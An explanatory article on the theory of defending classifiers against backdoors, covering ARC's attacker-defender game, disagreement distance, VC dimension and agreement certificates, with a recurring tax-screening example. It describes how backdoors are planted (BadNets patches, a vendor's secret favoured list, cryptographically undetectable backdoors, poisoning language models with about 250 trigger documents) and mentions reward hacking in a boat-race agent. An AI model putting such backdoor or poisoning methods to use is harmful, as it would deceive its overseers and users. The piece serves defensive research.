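# Defendability of classifiers: what counts as a nearby valid alternative and why distance matters

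## The game that defines a defendable class of classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example tax returns into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. An attacker who can alter a classifier may be able to change its answer on one particular input while leaving its behaviour almost everywhere else unchanged. A class of classifiers is defendable if a defender who receives one classifier and one input can tell, with high probability, whether an attacker has made such a change at that input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced defendability in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which defines it through a game between an attacker and a defender. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference.

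The game takes most of its vocabulary from the theory of learning from examples, which is about forty years old.

### Classifiers, classes and distributions

Each classifier in the game is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. The original classifier and any replacement must both come from a set of classifiers called a function class, written F. F might contain every decision tree below a certain size, or every function that a neural network of fixed architecture can compute as its weights vary. Each function in F has a description, such as code or a list of weights, and one function can have several descriptions.

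The input distribution, D, is the probability distribution that ordinary inputs follow. For a tax office, D would describe the returns people actually file. The disagreement distance between two classifiers f and g, written |f - g|, is the probability that they give different answers on an input drawn from D. If two classifiers differ on 20 out of a million equally likely returns, their distance is 0.00002.

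### PAC learning and VC dimension

Suppose the target is an unknown function in F. A learner sees inputs drawn from D, each labeled with the target's output, and must produce a hypothesis, which is a guess at the whole function. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) set out a way to study which classes can be learned in a reasonable number of steps, and the model that grew from it is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In this model, the learner must, with a chosen high probability, produce a hypothesis whose disagreement distance from the target is below a chosen error. It must do this for every target in F and every distribution D. If its running time also grows at most polynomially in n, the inverse of the chosen error, and the inverse of the allowed failure probability, the class is efficiently PAC learnable.

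*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a small example. The target is the concept of a man of "medium build", defined by a range of weights and a range of heights, which form a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner looks at randomly chosen men, each marked as medium build or not, and draws the tightest rectangle around those who are. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so every mistake falls in the gap between the two. Blumer and colleagues split that gap into four strips, one along each side, and showed that (4/error) × ln(4/failure probability) examples are enough to make all four thin. For an error of 10 per cent and a failure probability of 5 per cent, that is 176 men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights in the population.

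Other classes need more examples, and how many depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set that F shatters. In the class of intervals on a line, for example, each function outputs 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. This class shatters any two points, because some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each point some interval contains it alone. It can't shatter three points, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2. For the rectangles of the previous example it is 4.

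Blumer and colleagues proved that, leaving computing time aside, a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Every class over strings of n bits is finite and therefore has a finite VC dimension, so what matters is how large d is. If F shatters a set of inputs, it contains a function that changes the answer at one of them and keeps it at all the others. An attacker needs this freedom, which is why defence stops being possible at a permitted distance of about 1/d.

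### Backdoors and the case for checking at run time

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger but leaves its behavior on other inputs largely unchanged. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Other attackers modify the trained model directly instead of its training data.

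*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax office that lacks the expertise to build its own screening model and buys one from a company called Eve. The model is 90 per cent accurate on ordinary returns, and returns it marks as honest pass without human review. Eve has built in a secret list of favoured people whose returns the model always marks as honest. The office will not discover this by testing the model on a random sample of returns, because too few people are on the list to show up in the sample.

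In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker, like Eve, may swap the original for any function in F that is close enough to it, by whatever means, and need not work through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with full access to the model, and with as many labelled observations of the trigger condition as the attacker used, can reconstruct that condition by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. Kaneko notes that such an attacker never gets to choose the function directly, a power that the harder cases of the game depend on.

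Inspecting a model before deployment, with no particular input in mind, is not enough to guarantee in general that it has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can sometimes make a backdoor computationally infeasible to detect this way, even for a defender who has the model's complete description. The proof concerns what an attacker can achieve in principle, and inspection does catch some backdoors. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), AI agents could identify the anomalous weight edits that planted one.

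The game therefore puts the defence at run time, when the defender has a specific input and must decide whether it is the trigger. This is a narrower question than whether any of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is a trigger, but for many purposes it is the one that matters, since a backdoor does harm only when somebody activates it. Christiano and colleagues point out that run-time detection is enough when the attacker has a single opportunity to modify the model, because the defender in effect moves last. The tax office could send a flagged return to a human auditor. If the answers are binary and the input really is the trigger, the office could even recover the original answer by reversing the one the model now gives.

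### The moves

Before play starts, everyone knows the class F, the permitted distance ε and the tolerated failure probability δ. The defender commits to a detection strategy, an algorithm that may use randomness and either accepts or rejects. The attacker knows this algorithm. The game then goes as follows.

1. The attacker chooses the input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
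3. The attacker, having seen x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives. On one side of the coin it is the clean pair (f, x), where x is a fresh random input from D. On the other it is the tampered pair (f*, x*).
5. The detection strategy accepts or rejects the pair.

The attacker must pick an f* that is close to the original, with |f - f*| ≤ ε, and differs from it on the trigger, with f*(x*) ≠ f(x*). A function in F that meets both conditions is an ε-valid alternative.

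The defender wins by accepting a clean pair or rejecting a tampered one. The defender also wins on a tampered pair, regardless of the output, if f* is not ε-valid. Without this rule, the attacker could set f* equal to f, which would make clean and tampered pairs indistinguishable, and the defender would lose half the time. The rule also covers triggers for which F contains no ε-valid alternative. If all members of a class lie more than ε apart, the defender can accept every pair and never lose.

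The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 - δ if some detection strategy wins this game with probability at least 1 - δ against every attacker. Random guessing wins half the time, so the definition is informative only when 1 - δ is above one half.

The defender receives a function f', which is either f or f*, along with an input x'. The detection strategy gets the full description of f', the input x', the answer f'(x'), and the values of ε and δ. It can also request fresh inputs drawn from D, each labelled by f'. The defender could compute these labels from the description, so the samples are useful mainly because they show what ordinary inputs look like. The defender never sees an answer from f unless f is the received function. If the received function is f*, up to a fraction ε of the labels may be wrong, and nothing marks which ones. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work on the tax example,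 some of the defences can use correctly labelled samples.

The word "attacker" is shorthand for "for every possible choice". The definition requires a detection strategy such that, for all D and all f in F, the average over x* of the minimum over f* of the defender's chance of winning is at least 1 - δ. The choices of D, f and f* are therefore worst cases, while x* is averaged over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains the paper and the worry that motivates it, which is that AI systems might behave well only during training. It defends assuming the worst case for f, even though an honest developer usually builds the original model in practice, because the defender may know very little about that model. A guarantee that holds for every f doesn't require such knowledge. f also doesn't have to be accurate about the world, because the "right" answer on x' is defined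 as the one f gives.

The game averages only over the trigger, so a class can be defendable even if defence is impossible on some inputs, provided those inputs are rare under D. Suppose an attacker can make clean and tampered pairs look identical on inputs with a tenth of the probability, and the defender judges every other pair correctly. The defender is then right half the time on that tenth and wins 95 per cent of games overall.

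### Why the trigger is random, and why it comes between f and f*

An attacker who could choose the trigger would win easily in almost any class. ARC argues that the attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs and choose as the trigger an input on which they disagree. Either function could be the original and the other the replacement, so in general the defender could do no better than chance. In the game, the trigger is random and the attacker learns it only after committing to f, which breaks this symmetry.

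The timing matters as much as the randomness, as an example from Christiano and colleagues shows. Let F consist of the point functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Take the inputs to be strings of 10 bits, which gives 1,024 inputs and 1,024 functions, and let D be uniform. This class is very simple. Its VC dimension is 1, because it can label any one input either way but contains no function that returns 1 on two inputs.

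If the attacker could break the rule and see x* before choosing f, it could choose the point function at x* as the original and the point function at another, randomly picked input b as the replacement. The two functions differ only at x* and b, so their distance is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, and they disagree on the trigger. The replacement is ε-valid for any ε of at least 2/1,024.

In a clean deal, the defender receives the point function at x* and a fresh random input. In a tampered deal, the defender receives the point function at b and the input x*. Either way, the defender sees a point function at a random location and an independent random input, so the two deals have exactly the same probability distribution. (A small adjustment handles the one case in 1,024 where b equals x*.) No detection strategy can therefore win more than half the time, however much computing power or sampling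 it uses.

In this case, f already had an exceptional answer at x*, and the attacker removed it. Christiano and colleagues call this removing an existing backdoor. The defender has to flag the resulting function even though it behaves at x* as nearly every member of the class would.

The same class is easy to defend when the moves are in the proper order, because the attacker must commit to the point function f at some input a before the trigger x* is drawn. With probability 1,023/1,024, x* differs from a, so f(x*) = 0 and f* must be the point function at x*, the only function in F that outputs 1 there. In a tampered deal, the defender therefore almost always sees a function that outputs 1 on the supplied input, while in a clean deal this happens with probability 1/1,024. A defender who rejects whenever f'(x') = 1 wins about 99.9 per cent of games.

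The attacker may also choose D, and could try to defeat this rule by choosing one under which the input a is very common, so that the defender keeps rejecting clean pairs. The defender can prevent this by using the samples to estimate how often the received function answers 1 on ordinary inputs. If the fraction is more than ε, the defender should accept, because an ε-valid alternative that answers 1 only at x* cannot do so that often. The amended rule fails with probability at most ε for any D, apart from errors in estimating that fraction, which the defender can make as small as it likes with more samples.

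Drawing the trigger after the attacker had fixed both f and f* would be no better. A valid f* disagrees with f on inputs of total probability at most ε, so a random trigger would nearly always miss those inputs. The defender could then accept every pair and lose at most a fraction ε/2 of games. Drawing x* after f and before f* avoids both trivial outcomes, because the attacker can tailor f* to the trigger but must choose f without knowing it.

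This order leaves out some attackers we would like to cover. Eve chose the names on her list, but in the game she must favour one randomly assigned taxpayer without detection. In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, nature supplies the distribution and the attacker chooses the input, which fits Eve better. However, their guarantees need assumptions about the true labels, for instance that they lie close to a linear or polynomial function. They also require less of the defender, whose answer must be accurate on average and hardly depend on whether the model contains a backdoor. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender must in effect recover the output of f on the one input at hand.

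## Deciding which alternative classifiers are nearby and valid

An ε-valid alternative belongs to F, lies within ε of the original f, and differs from f on the trigger. Whether a given input has such an alternative depends on F, D and ε. With only ten possible inputs, we can check every case by hand.

### Ten inputs and a cut-off

Suppose the tax office grades each return from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it looks, and all ten grades are equally common. Each classifier fₜ in F flags every return graded t or higher, so fₜ(x) = 1 when x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. The cut-off t can be any whole number from 1, which flags every return, to 11, which flags none, so F has 11 members. The original classifier is f₆, which flags grades 6 to 10.

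Moving the cut-off by one step changes the answer on one input, which is a distance of 0.1. f₅ differs from f₆ only on input 5, f₄ on inputs 4 and 5, f₇ on input 6, and f₈ on inputs 6 and 7. At ε = 0.2 these four functions are the only neighbours of f₆, so only inputs 4 to 7 have a valid alternative. If the trigger is 7, for example, the attacker can use f₈. If it is 9, the attacker needs a cut-off of at least 10, which also changes the answers on 6, 7 and 8, giving a distance of at least 0.4.

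At ε = 0.1 only f₅ and f₇ remain, and only inputs 5 and 6 have a valid alternative. Below 0.1 no input has one, because any two members of the class are at least 0.1 apart.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) describe this geometrically in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. The members of F within distance ε of f form a ball of radius ε around f, and the ball's disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of its members differ. There are only two possible answers, so on any such input one of the two members must differ from f, and the disagreement region is therefore exactly the set of inputs with an ε-valid alternative. For f₆ at ε = 0.2, the region is {4, 5, 6, 7}, and a random trigger lands in it 40 per cent of the time.

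### What goes wrong without each test

Without the distance test, the attacker could replace f₁, which answers 1 on every input, with f₁₁, which answers 0 on every input, or the reverse. The two classifiers differ on every possible trigger. If the attacker chooses the original by coin toss, the defender sees a random one of the two and a random input whether or not a swap took place, so the defender cannot win more than half the time. Such a swap would hardly be a backdoor, because the office would notice at once that its classifier had started flagging everybody or nobody.

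The trigger test requires an alternative to differ from f on the trigger. Without it, an attacker given trigger 9 could hand over f₇, and the defender would lose by accepting even though the return would get the same answer from f₇ as from f. Christiano and colleagues also use the test to turn detection into prediction. If the alternative is valid, the received function f' agrees with f on the supplied input x' exactly when f' is f, so a defender who could work out f(x') would only have to compare it with f'(x').

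Dropping the membership test for the replacement helps the attacker only if the original might also have been outside F, which amounts to enlarging F. Suppose the original must still be one of the 11 cut-off functions but the replacement can be any function. Given trigger 9, the attacker could flip the answer on 9 alone, at a distance of only 0.1. But the result flags grades 8 and 10 and clears grade 9, which no cut-off function does, so a defender who knows F can reject it immediately.

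### Enlarging the class

Suppose F contains all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classifiers that give one of two answers on each of ten inputs, while f₆ remains the original and D remains uniform. The attacker can then flip the answer on any one input and leave the other nine unchanged, so every input has a valid alternative when ε is at least 0.1, and there is still none when ε is smaller.

The distance between f₆ and f₈ is 0.2 in either class, but f₆ has more neighbours among the 1,024 classifiers, and one that clears only grade 9 among the high grades no longer looks odd. An attacker can draw the original at random from the 1,024 and flip its answer on the trigger. The result is a random labelling paired with a random input, just like a clean pair, so the defender can do no better than chance.

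The disagreement region grows with the radius at a rate that depends on the class, and Balcan and colleagues describe this growth with the disagreement coefficient. They divide the probability of the region by the radius of the ball and take the largest value over all radii above a chosen minimum. For f₆ among the cut-off functions, the coefficient is 2, because each extra 0.1 of distance adds one input on either side. Among all labellings it is 10, because a radius of 0.1 already puts every input in the disagreement region. For classifiers that divide a k-dimensional ball with a flat boundary, it is at most π√k when inputs are uniform over the ball. A class can also be so sparse that it has no nearby alternatives. If F contained only f₁, f₆ and f₁₁, no input would have a valid alternative below ε = 0.5.

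### Changing the input distribution

We can also keep the 11 cut-off functions and change D instead, so that half of all returns have grade 6 and each of the other nine grades has probability 1/18, or about 0.056. As before, f₇ differs from f₆ only on input 6, but the distance between them is now 0.5. Every cut-off above 6 changes the answer on 6, so at ε = 0.2 the attacker can only lower the cut-off. f₅, f₄ and f₃ lie at distances of about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.17, and f₂ is slightly too far at 0.22. Only inputs 3, 4 and 5 have a valid alternative.

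The table gives, for each input, the smallest ε at which f₆ has a valid alternative there.

| Class and distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs, D uniform | 0.10 × 5 | 0.10 × 4 | 0.10 × 3 | 0.10 × 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 2 | 0.10 × 3 | 0.10 × 4 | 0.10 × 5 |
| All labellings, D uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
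| Cut-offs, half of D on input 6 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| All labellings, half of D on input 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Input 7 shows how F and D together determine the distance to an alternative. Under the uneven distribution it is exactly as rare as input 5, and in the class of all labellings the attacker can change the answer on it alone, at a distance of 0.06. Among cut-off functions, changing the answer on 7 means changing it on 6 as well, and 6 is common, so the distance rises to 0.56. Changing the answer on input 6 requires a large distance in both classes. In general, an input whose probability exceeds ε has no valid alternative in any class, because changing the answer on that input alone exceeds the permitted distance.

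### ε limits the attacker

Raising ε can only add alternatives, so a larger ε makes defence harder. This can confuse readers who know PAC learning, where a larger permitted error makes the learner's task easier, because in this game ε restricts the opponent. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for an efficient defence only when ε is below a bound that depends on n and δ. They note that without such a bound, even a defender with unlimited time would fail except in trivial cases.

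The defender has only one of the two functions and cannot measure the distance between them, so ε is an assumption about the attack. Testing can sometimes support that assumption. Suppose the office has kept the original's outputs on 3,000 randomly drawn returns that the attacker knew nothing about, and the received function matches all of them. If the two functions were more than 0.001 apart, the chance of a perfect match would be below 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

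### Why one distribution is not enough

Each row of the table uses a particular D, but a detection strategy has to work for every D the attacker might choose. A calculation for a single D is only an illustration and can make a class look safer than it is.

When the class contains all 1,024 labellings of the ten inputs and ε = 0.05, no input has a valid alternative under the uniform distribution, so the defender wins every game by accepting everything. But the attacker can instead use a distribution from the proofs of Christiano and colleagues, which gives nine of the inputs a probability of 0.05 each and the tenth a probability of 0.55. A classifier that changes the label of just one of the nine then differs from the original with probability exactly 0.05, which is allowed. If the attacker also chooses the original's labels on those nine inputs at random, the defender can only guess on them,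 and wins at most 0.55 + 0.45/2 = 77.5 per cent of games.

The cut-off functions do much better. The attacker can lower or raise any original cut-off, but only past inputs with a total probability of at most ε in either direction. So for any D, the inputs with a valid alternative have a total probability of at most 2ε. A defender who accepts every pair loses only when the coin selects the tampered pair and the trigger is one of these inputs, which happens in at most a fraction ε of games. At ε = 0.05, this defender wins at least 95 per cent of the time against any attacker.

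Christiano and colleagues also study an easier version of the game in which the distribution D is always uniform, and use it for decision trees. A defence that works in this version may fail when the attacker chooses D.

### What disagreement under D captures

Measuring distance by disagreement on ordinary inputs suits the problem well, because an attacker who wants to escape notice has to keep such disagreements rare. (How far apart two inputs are is a separate matter, on which the usual tests with perturbed inputs rely.)

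Like ordinary distance, the measure is also symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*. Because of the symmetry, whenever f* is a valid alternative to f on some input, f is also a valid alternative to f* there. A defender who holds only one of them can therefore look for the other within ε of it. By the triangle inequality, any two candidates found this way are at most 2ε apart.

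*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 models trained on the same number-theory task. Pairs of models agreed on 99.2 per cent of test inputs on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8 per cent. Honest retraining alone therefore produced disagreement distances of around 0.008. A backdoor that affects one input in a million would leave a model thousands of times closer to the original than these models are to one another.

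Two classifiers can be equally accurate without being close. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, and they make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20 per cent. Agents with the same score can also behave very differently. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started with ten agents that followed the track as intended in a simulated boat race. They then searched nearby weights for agents that behaved differently but kept the same score on an imperfect reward. Three of the ten searches ended with an agent that stepped on and off a single tile, collecting points without progressing round the track.

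### What disagreement under D misses

Inputs that D never produces don't affect the distance. If no return ever had grade 5, f₅ and f₆ would be at distance zero even though they are different functions. This does no harm within the game, since the trigger also comes from D and can never be 5. It matters when people use the classifier on inputs unlike those used to measure the distance. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks may agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences.

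Huang and colleagues found differences of this kind in small networks trained to remember three binary values. Starting from one trained network, they moved through weight space to others that still solved the task with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. When they required the networks to hold the values for longer, one network began to lose them. Another recovered less well when they disturbed its internal state.

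Disagreement also weights each input by its probability, regardless of the stakes. Wrongly clearing a large fraud counts the same as wrongly flagging an equally common honest return. The trigger test partly makes up for this, because it treats a change on the one input in question as decisive however rare that input is.

### Squared error for numerical outputs

For models that return a number, such as a risk score, counting any difference between two scores as a disagreement would be too strict, so Christiano and colleagues suggest using the average squared difference. The alternative f* must satisfy E[(f*(x) - f(x))²] ≤ ε, where E is the average over inputs drawn from D, and must differ from f by at least 1 on the trigger. When the outputs are only 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 where the functions disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the definition reduces to the earlier one.

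Squared error depends on the size of each change, but a small change everywhere can have the same squared error as a large change on a few inputs. Adding 0.1 to every score gives a squared error of 0.01, and so does changing one score in a hundred by a full point. Only the second change can satisfy the trigger condition. But if the office flags every return with a score above 0.5, a shift from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses its decision, even though the change is far less than 1. The choice of units also matters, because multiplying all scores by ten turns the same shift into a full point.

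ARC's results use binary outputs, to which the VC dimension applies. ARC suggests thinking of this as reading a model's output one bit at a time, and doesn't expect the restriction to fundamentally change what the results mean.

### Distance between parameters

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The straight-line distance between two lists of parameters is easy to compute, requires no input distribution, and measures how much somebody edited the model. But it can be a poor guide to behaviour, since a small change in parameters can change behaviour a lot, and networks with very different parameters can behave alike.

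Wu and colleagues describe a six-parameter network that sorts points in a square into two classes. Two parameter settings only 0.283 apart disagree on 85 per cent of points when the points cluster around the centre, and on 91 per cent when they are uniform over the square. Another two settings are 3.959 apart, fourteen times as far, but disagree on only 14 per cent of the clustered points and 8 per cent of the uniform ones.

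Parameters can even move a long way without changing the function at all. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that do this. One swaps two hidden units along with all their connections. Another applies to networks with ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It multiplies the weights going into a unit by a positive number and divides the weights coming out by the same number. For example, if a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, we can change them to 1,000 and 0.001. The parameters move by about 999, but every output stays the same. Similar transformations exist in transformers, the networks behind current language models.

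A limit on parameter distance therefore describes an attacker who can make only small edits, and is of little use for modeling one who can replace the whole file. This problem doesn't arise in the game because F is a set of functions, so two descriptions of the same function are at distance zero.

### The share of training examples changed

When the attacker acts by changing the training data, a natural measure of distance is how much of the data it changed. Balcan and colleagues define the distance between two datasets of equal size as the fraction of examples they don't share, so replacing 10 examples out of 1,000 gives a distance of 0.01. This describes the attacker's access well. A company that buys data from many suppliers may know roughly what share each one controls, but have no idea how much that supplier could change the final model.

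However, the share is a poor guide to the effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, because the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

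In these experiments, the poisoned models still wrote coherent text when the phrase was absent. The disagreement distance therefore depends mainly on how often the phrase occurs under D, which we can't infer from the share of poisoned documents. To derive a limit on function distance from a limit on changed examples, we also need an argument about how the model learned from those examples.

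## Certifying that no nearby classifier disagrees on an input

Suppose the tax office holds a received function f' and wants to know whether it can rely on the answer for one return. The strictest standard it can apply is to require that every classifier in F within disagreement distance ε of f' give the same answer on that return. If they all do, no attacker limited to ε-valid alternatives can have changed the answer. A demonstration that they all agree is called an agreement certificate.

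### Why a certified answer is safe

Suppose the attacker made a swap, so that f' is an ε-valid alternative f* to the original f. Then |f - f*| ≤ ε, so f lies within ε of f', and the rules of the game place f in F. The original is therefore one of the classifiers that agree on x', so f(x') = f'(x'). But an ε-valid alternative must differ from the original on the trigger, so x' cannot be the trigger.

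With the 11 cut-off functions on ten equally common grades and ε = 0.2, the office might receive f₈, which flags grades 8 to 10. The other cut-off functions within 0.2 of it are f₆, f₇, f₉ and f₁₀. All five functions clear grades 1 to 5 and flag grade 10, so those six grades have certificates. If the attacker replaced f₆ with f₈ to clear a return of grade 7, that return has no certificate, because f₆ flags it.

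The proof does not depend on how the attacker obtained the input, so the certificate holds even if the attacker chose the trigger or saw it before choosing f. It therefore also covers Eve and her list of favoured taxpayers. If the original and the replacement are interchangeable on such a trigger, it never receives a certificate.

If the original was not in F, or the attacker moved further than ε, unanimity proves nothing about what the original would have output. A defender who estimates distances from samples of D should search a radius slightly larger than ε to allow for sampling error.

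### The price on clean inputs

A defender can use certificates to detect tampering by accepting a pair when the input has a certificate and rejecting it otherwise. Let p be the probability that an input drawn from D falls in the disagreement region of the ball of radius ε around f. This defender never loses on a tampered pair, and it loses on a clean pair exactly when the input falls in that region. Half of all deals are clean, so it wins with probability 1 - p/2.

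A defender that accepts everything wins exactly as often, because it loses only on tampered pairs whose trigger has a valid alternative, and a trigger again has one with probability p. For f₆ at ε = 0.2, p is 0.4 and both defenders win 80 per cent of games.

Requiring certificates therefore scores no better in the game than accepting every answer, but it changes which mistakes the defender makes. The office that accepts every answer lets tampered ones through, while the office that requires certificates sends some honest returns to a human auditor unnecessarily. The difference matters most when the attacker picks the trigger, because the office that requires certificates then catches every attack and the other office catches none of them.

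A swap can also leave fewer ordinary inputs with certificates. Any classifier within ε of f* is within 2ε of f, by the triangle inequality, so every input that lacks a certificate after a swap lies in the disagreement region of radius 2ε around f. If that region is small, the office can still certify most returns while unknowingly using a backdoored classifier.

### How large the disagreement region can get

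The disagreement coefficient, θ, is the largest ratio of the region's probability to the ball's radius, over radii above ε. Therefore p ≤ θε, and certify-or-reject wins with probability at least 1 - θε/2. For f₆ at ε = 0.2, θ is 2 and p equals θε, which is 0.4.

The coefficient depends on D, which the attacker chooses in the game. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found its worst-case value, which they call the star number. This is the size of the largest star set. A set of inputs is a star set if F contains some f such that, for each input in the set, another function in F differs from f on that input and on no other input in the set. If D is uniform over a star set of t inputs, each of these other functions is at distance 1/t from f. A ball of radius 1/t around f therefore puts every input in the set in the disagreement region, so the coefficient is at least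 t.

The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension, but it can be far larger. It is 2 for cut-offs on a line. For intervals on a line, the VC dimension is 2 but the star number is infinite, because however many points we choose, we can start from an interval that misses them all and move to a tiny interval around any one of them. Requiring a minimum width makes the star number finite. Hanneke and Yang show that for intervals of width at least w, on inputs between 0 and 1, it is between 2/w and 2/w + 2 (with 2/w rounded down). If every interval must be at least 0.1 wide, the star number is at most 22. At ε = 0.001, at most 2.2 per cent of ordinary inputs then lack a certificate, whatever D the attacker picks.

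The disagreement coefficient of decision trees also depends on detailed assumptions. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gave the first explicit bounds on it. If the n data points fill a regular grid and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice, the coefficient for trees of height k grows no faster than (ln n)ᵏ. Both conditions are necessary for a bound of this kind. For example, on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a tree that may test one feature twice can answer 1 on a single column and 0 everywhere else. It then differs from the tree that always answers 0 on only 1 per cent of the points. Because this works for any column, every point is in the disagreement region around the always-0 tree at ε = 0.01.

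Even if no path repeats a feature, the points may all lie on a diagonal line instead of filling a grid. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show that a tree can then single out any one of the n points, so no input can be certified at a radius of 1/n.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

Learning theorists used unanimity to decide when to trust an answer long before anyone applied it to backdoors. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied learners that output a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They called a learner reliable if its program is never wrong when it answers yes or no. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they also required that, with high probability, the program rarely gives that answer.

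Their learner keeps a list of every candidate formula that fits the examples, and the program uses an answer only when all the candidates agree. The true formula is on the list, so a unanimous answer must be right. In one of their illustrations, the tax definition of a dependent, the examples may never show whether an underage great-great-great-granddaughter counts if all the generations in between have died. A reliable program may answer "I don't know" about her, which does little harm because such cases are so rare.

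El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) studied a related model, perfect selective classification. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a selection function that determines which inputs the classifier labels. Coverage is the probability that the classifier labels an input. For agreement certificates on a clean classifier, coverage is 1 - p.

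Both models assume that the training examples carry correct labels. Balcan and colleagues extended them to examples that an attacker has corrupted.

### Certifying an answer from corrupted data

In this setting, the defender holds a training set instead of a classifier. A target function in F labelled the original examples, and the attacker then replaced up to a fraction η of them, possibly with one test input in mind. For each test input, the learner outputs an answer and a corruption level. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the target function belongs to F and the attacker replaced no more than that fraction of the examples.

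This guarantee is stronger than the one in earlier theoretical work on targeted poisoning, which certified only that a limited attacker could not have changed the learner's answer. Balcan and colleagues point out that a learner that ignores its data and always answers "negative" would meet the weaker guarantee on every input.

For each of the two possible answers on the test input x, the algorithm finds the lowest training error that any classifier in F can achieve while giving that answer, then compares the two errors. Suppose there are 1,000 training returns. The best classifier that labels x honest makes no mistakes on them, and the best one that labels x suspicious makes 31, an error of 0.031. The learner then outputs "honest", with a guarantee against 3 per cent corruption.

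The target fits the original examples perfectly, so its mistakes on the received set can only come from corrupted examples. If x were suspicious, the target would make at least 31 mistakes, which an attacker limited to corrupting 30 examples can't cause. In general, the level is the larger of the two errors minus 1/m, where m is the number of examples. If the two errors are equal, the learner gives no guarantee.

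An ordinary training procedure can force a desired label on x, provided it finds the classifier in F that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The learner adds 1,001 copies of x, all with the desired label, to the 1,000 returns. A classifier that gives x a different label then makes at least 1,001 mistakes, while one that gives x the desired label makes at most 1,000. So if F contains any classifier that gives x the desired label, the procedure must return one. This requires two training runs for every test input.

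### Why a data budget counts twice

A limit on corrupted examples also implies a looser limit on function distance. An attacker with budget η can make the target err on a fraction η of the received data, so the learner has to keep every member of F with error at most η as a candidate. A candidate can disagree with the target on the examples the attacker changed and on those where the candidate itself is wrong, so every candidate is within 2η of the target, measured on the original examples. With 1,000 examples and η = 0.03, that is up to 30 disagreements of each kind, or 60 in all.

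By the same reasoning, a single trained model that belongs to F and has error at most η on the corrupted data lies within distance 2η of the target on the original examples. When the sample is large enough relative to the VC dimension of F, distances on the sample are close to distances under D. A poisoning budget of η = 1 per cent then corresponds to a permitted distance ε of about 0.02.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the factor of two is unavoidable. If a test input x lies outside the agreement region of the ball of radius 2η around the target f, some h in the ball disagrees with f on x. If f and h disagree on 60 of the 1,000 returns in the example, the attacker labels 30 of these according to f and the other 30 according to h, and leaves the other labels unchanged.

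The resulting data could have come from either f or h, with 30 labels changed in each case. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so whichever answer it certifies for x at the 3 per cent level is wrong in one of them. No learner can therefore certify x against every attack within that budget. The algorithm does certify every input on which the whole ball agrees, so no other learner with this guarantee can certify more inputs.

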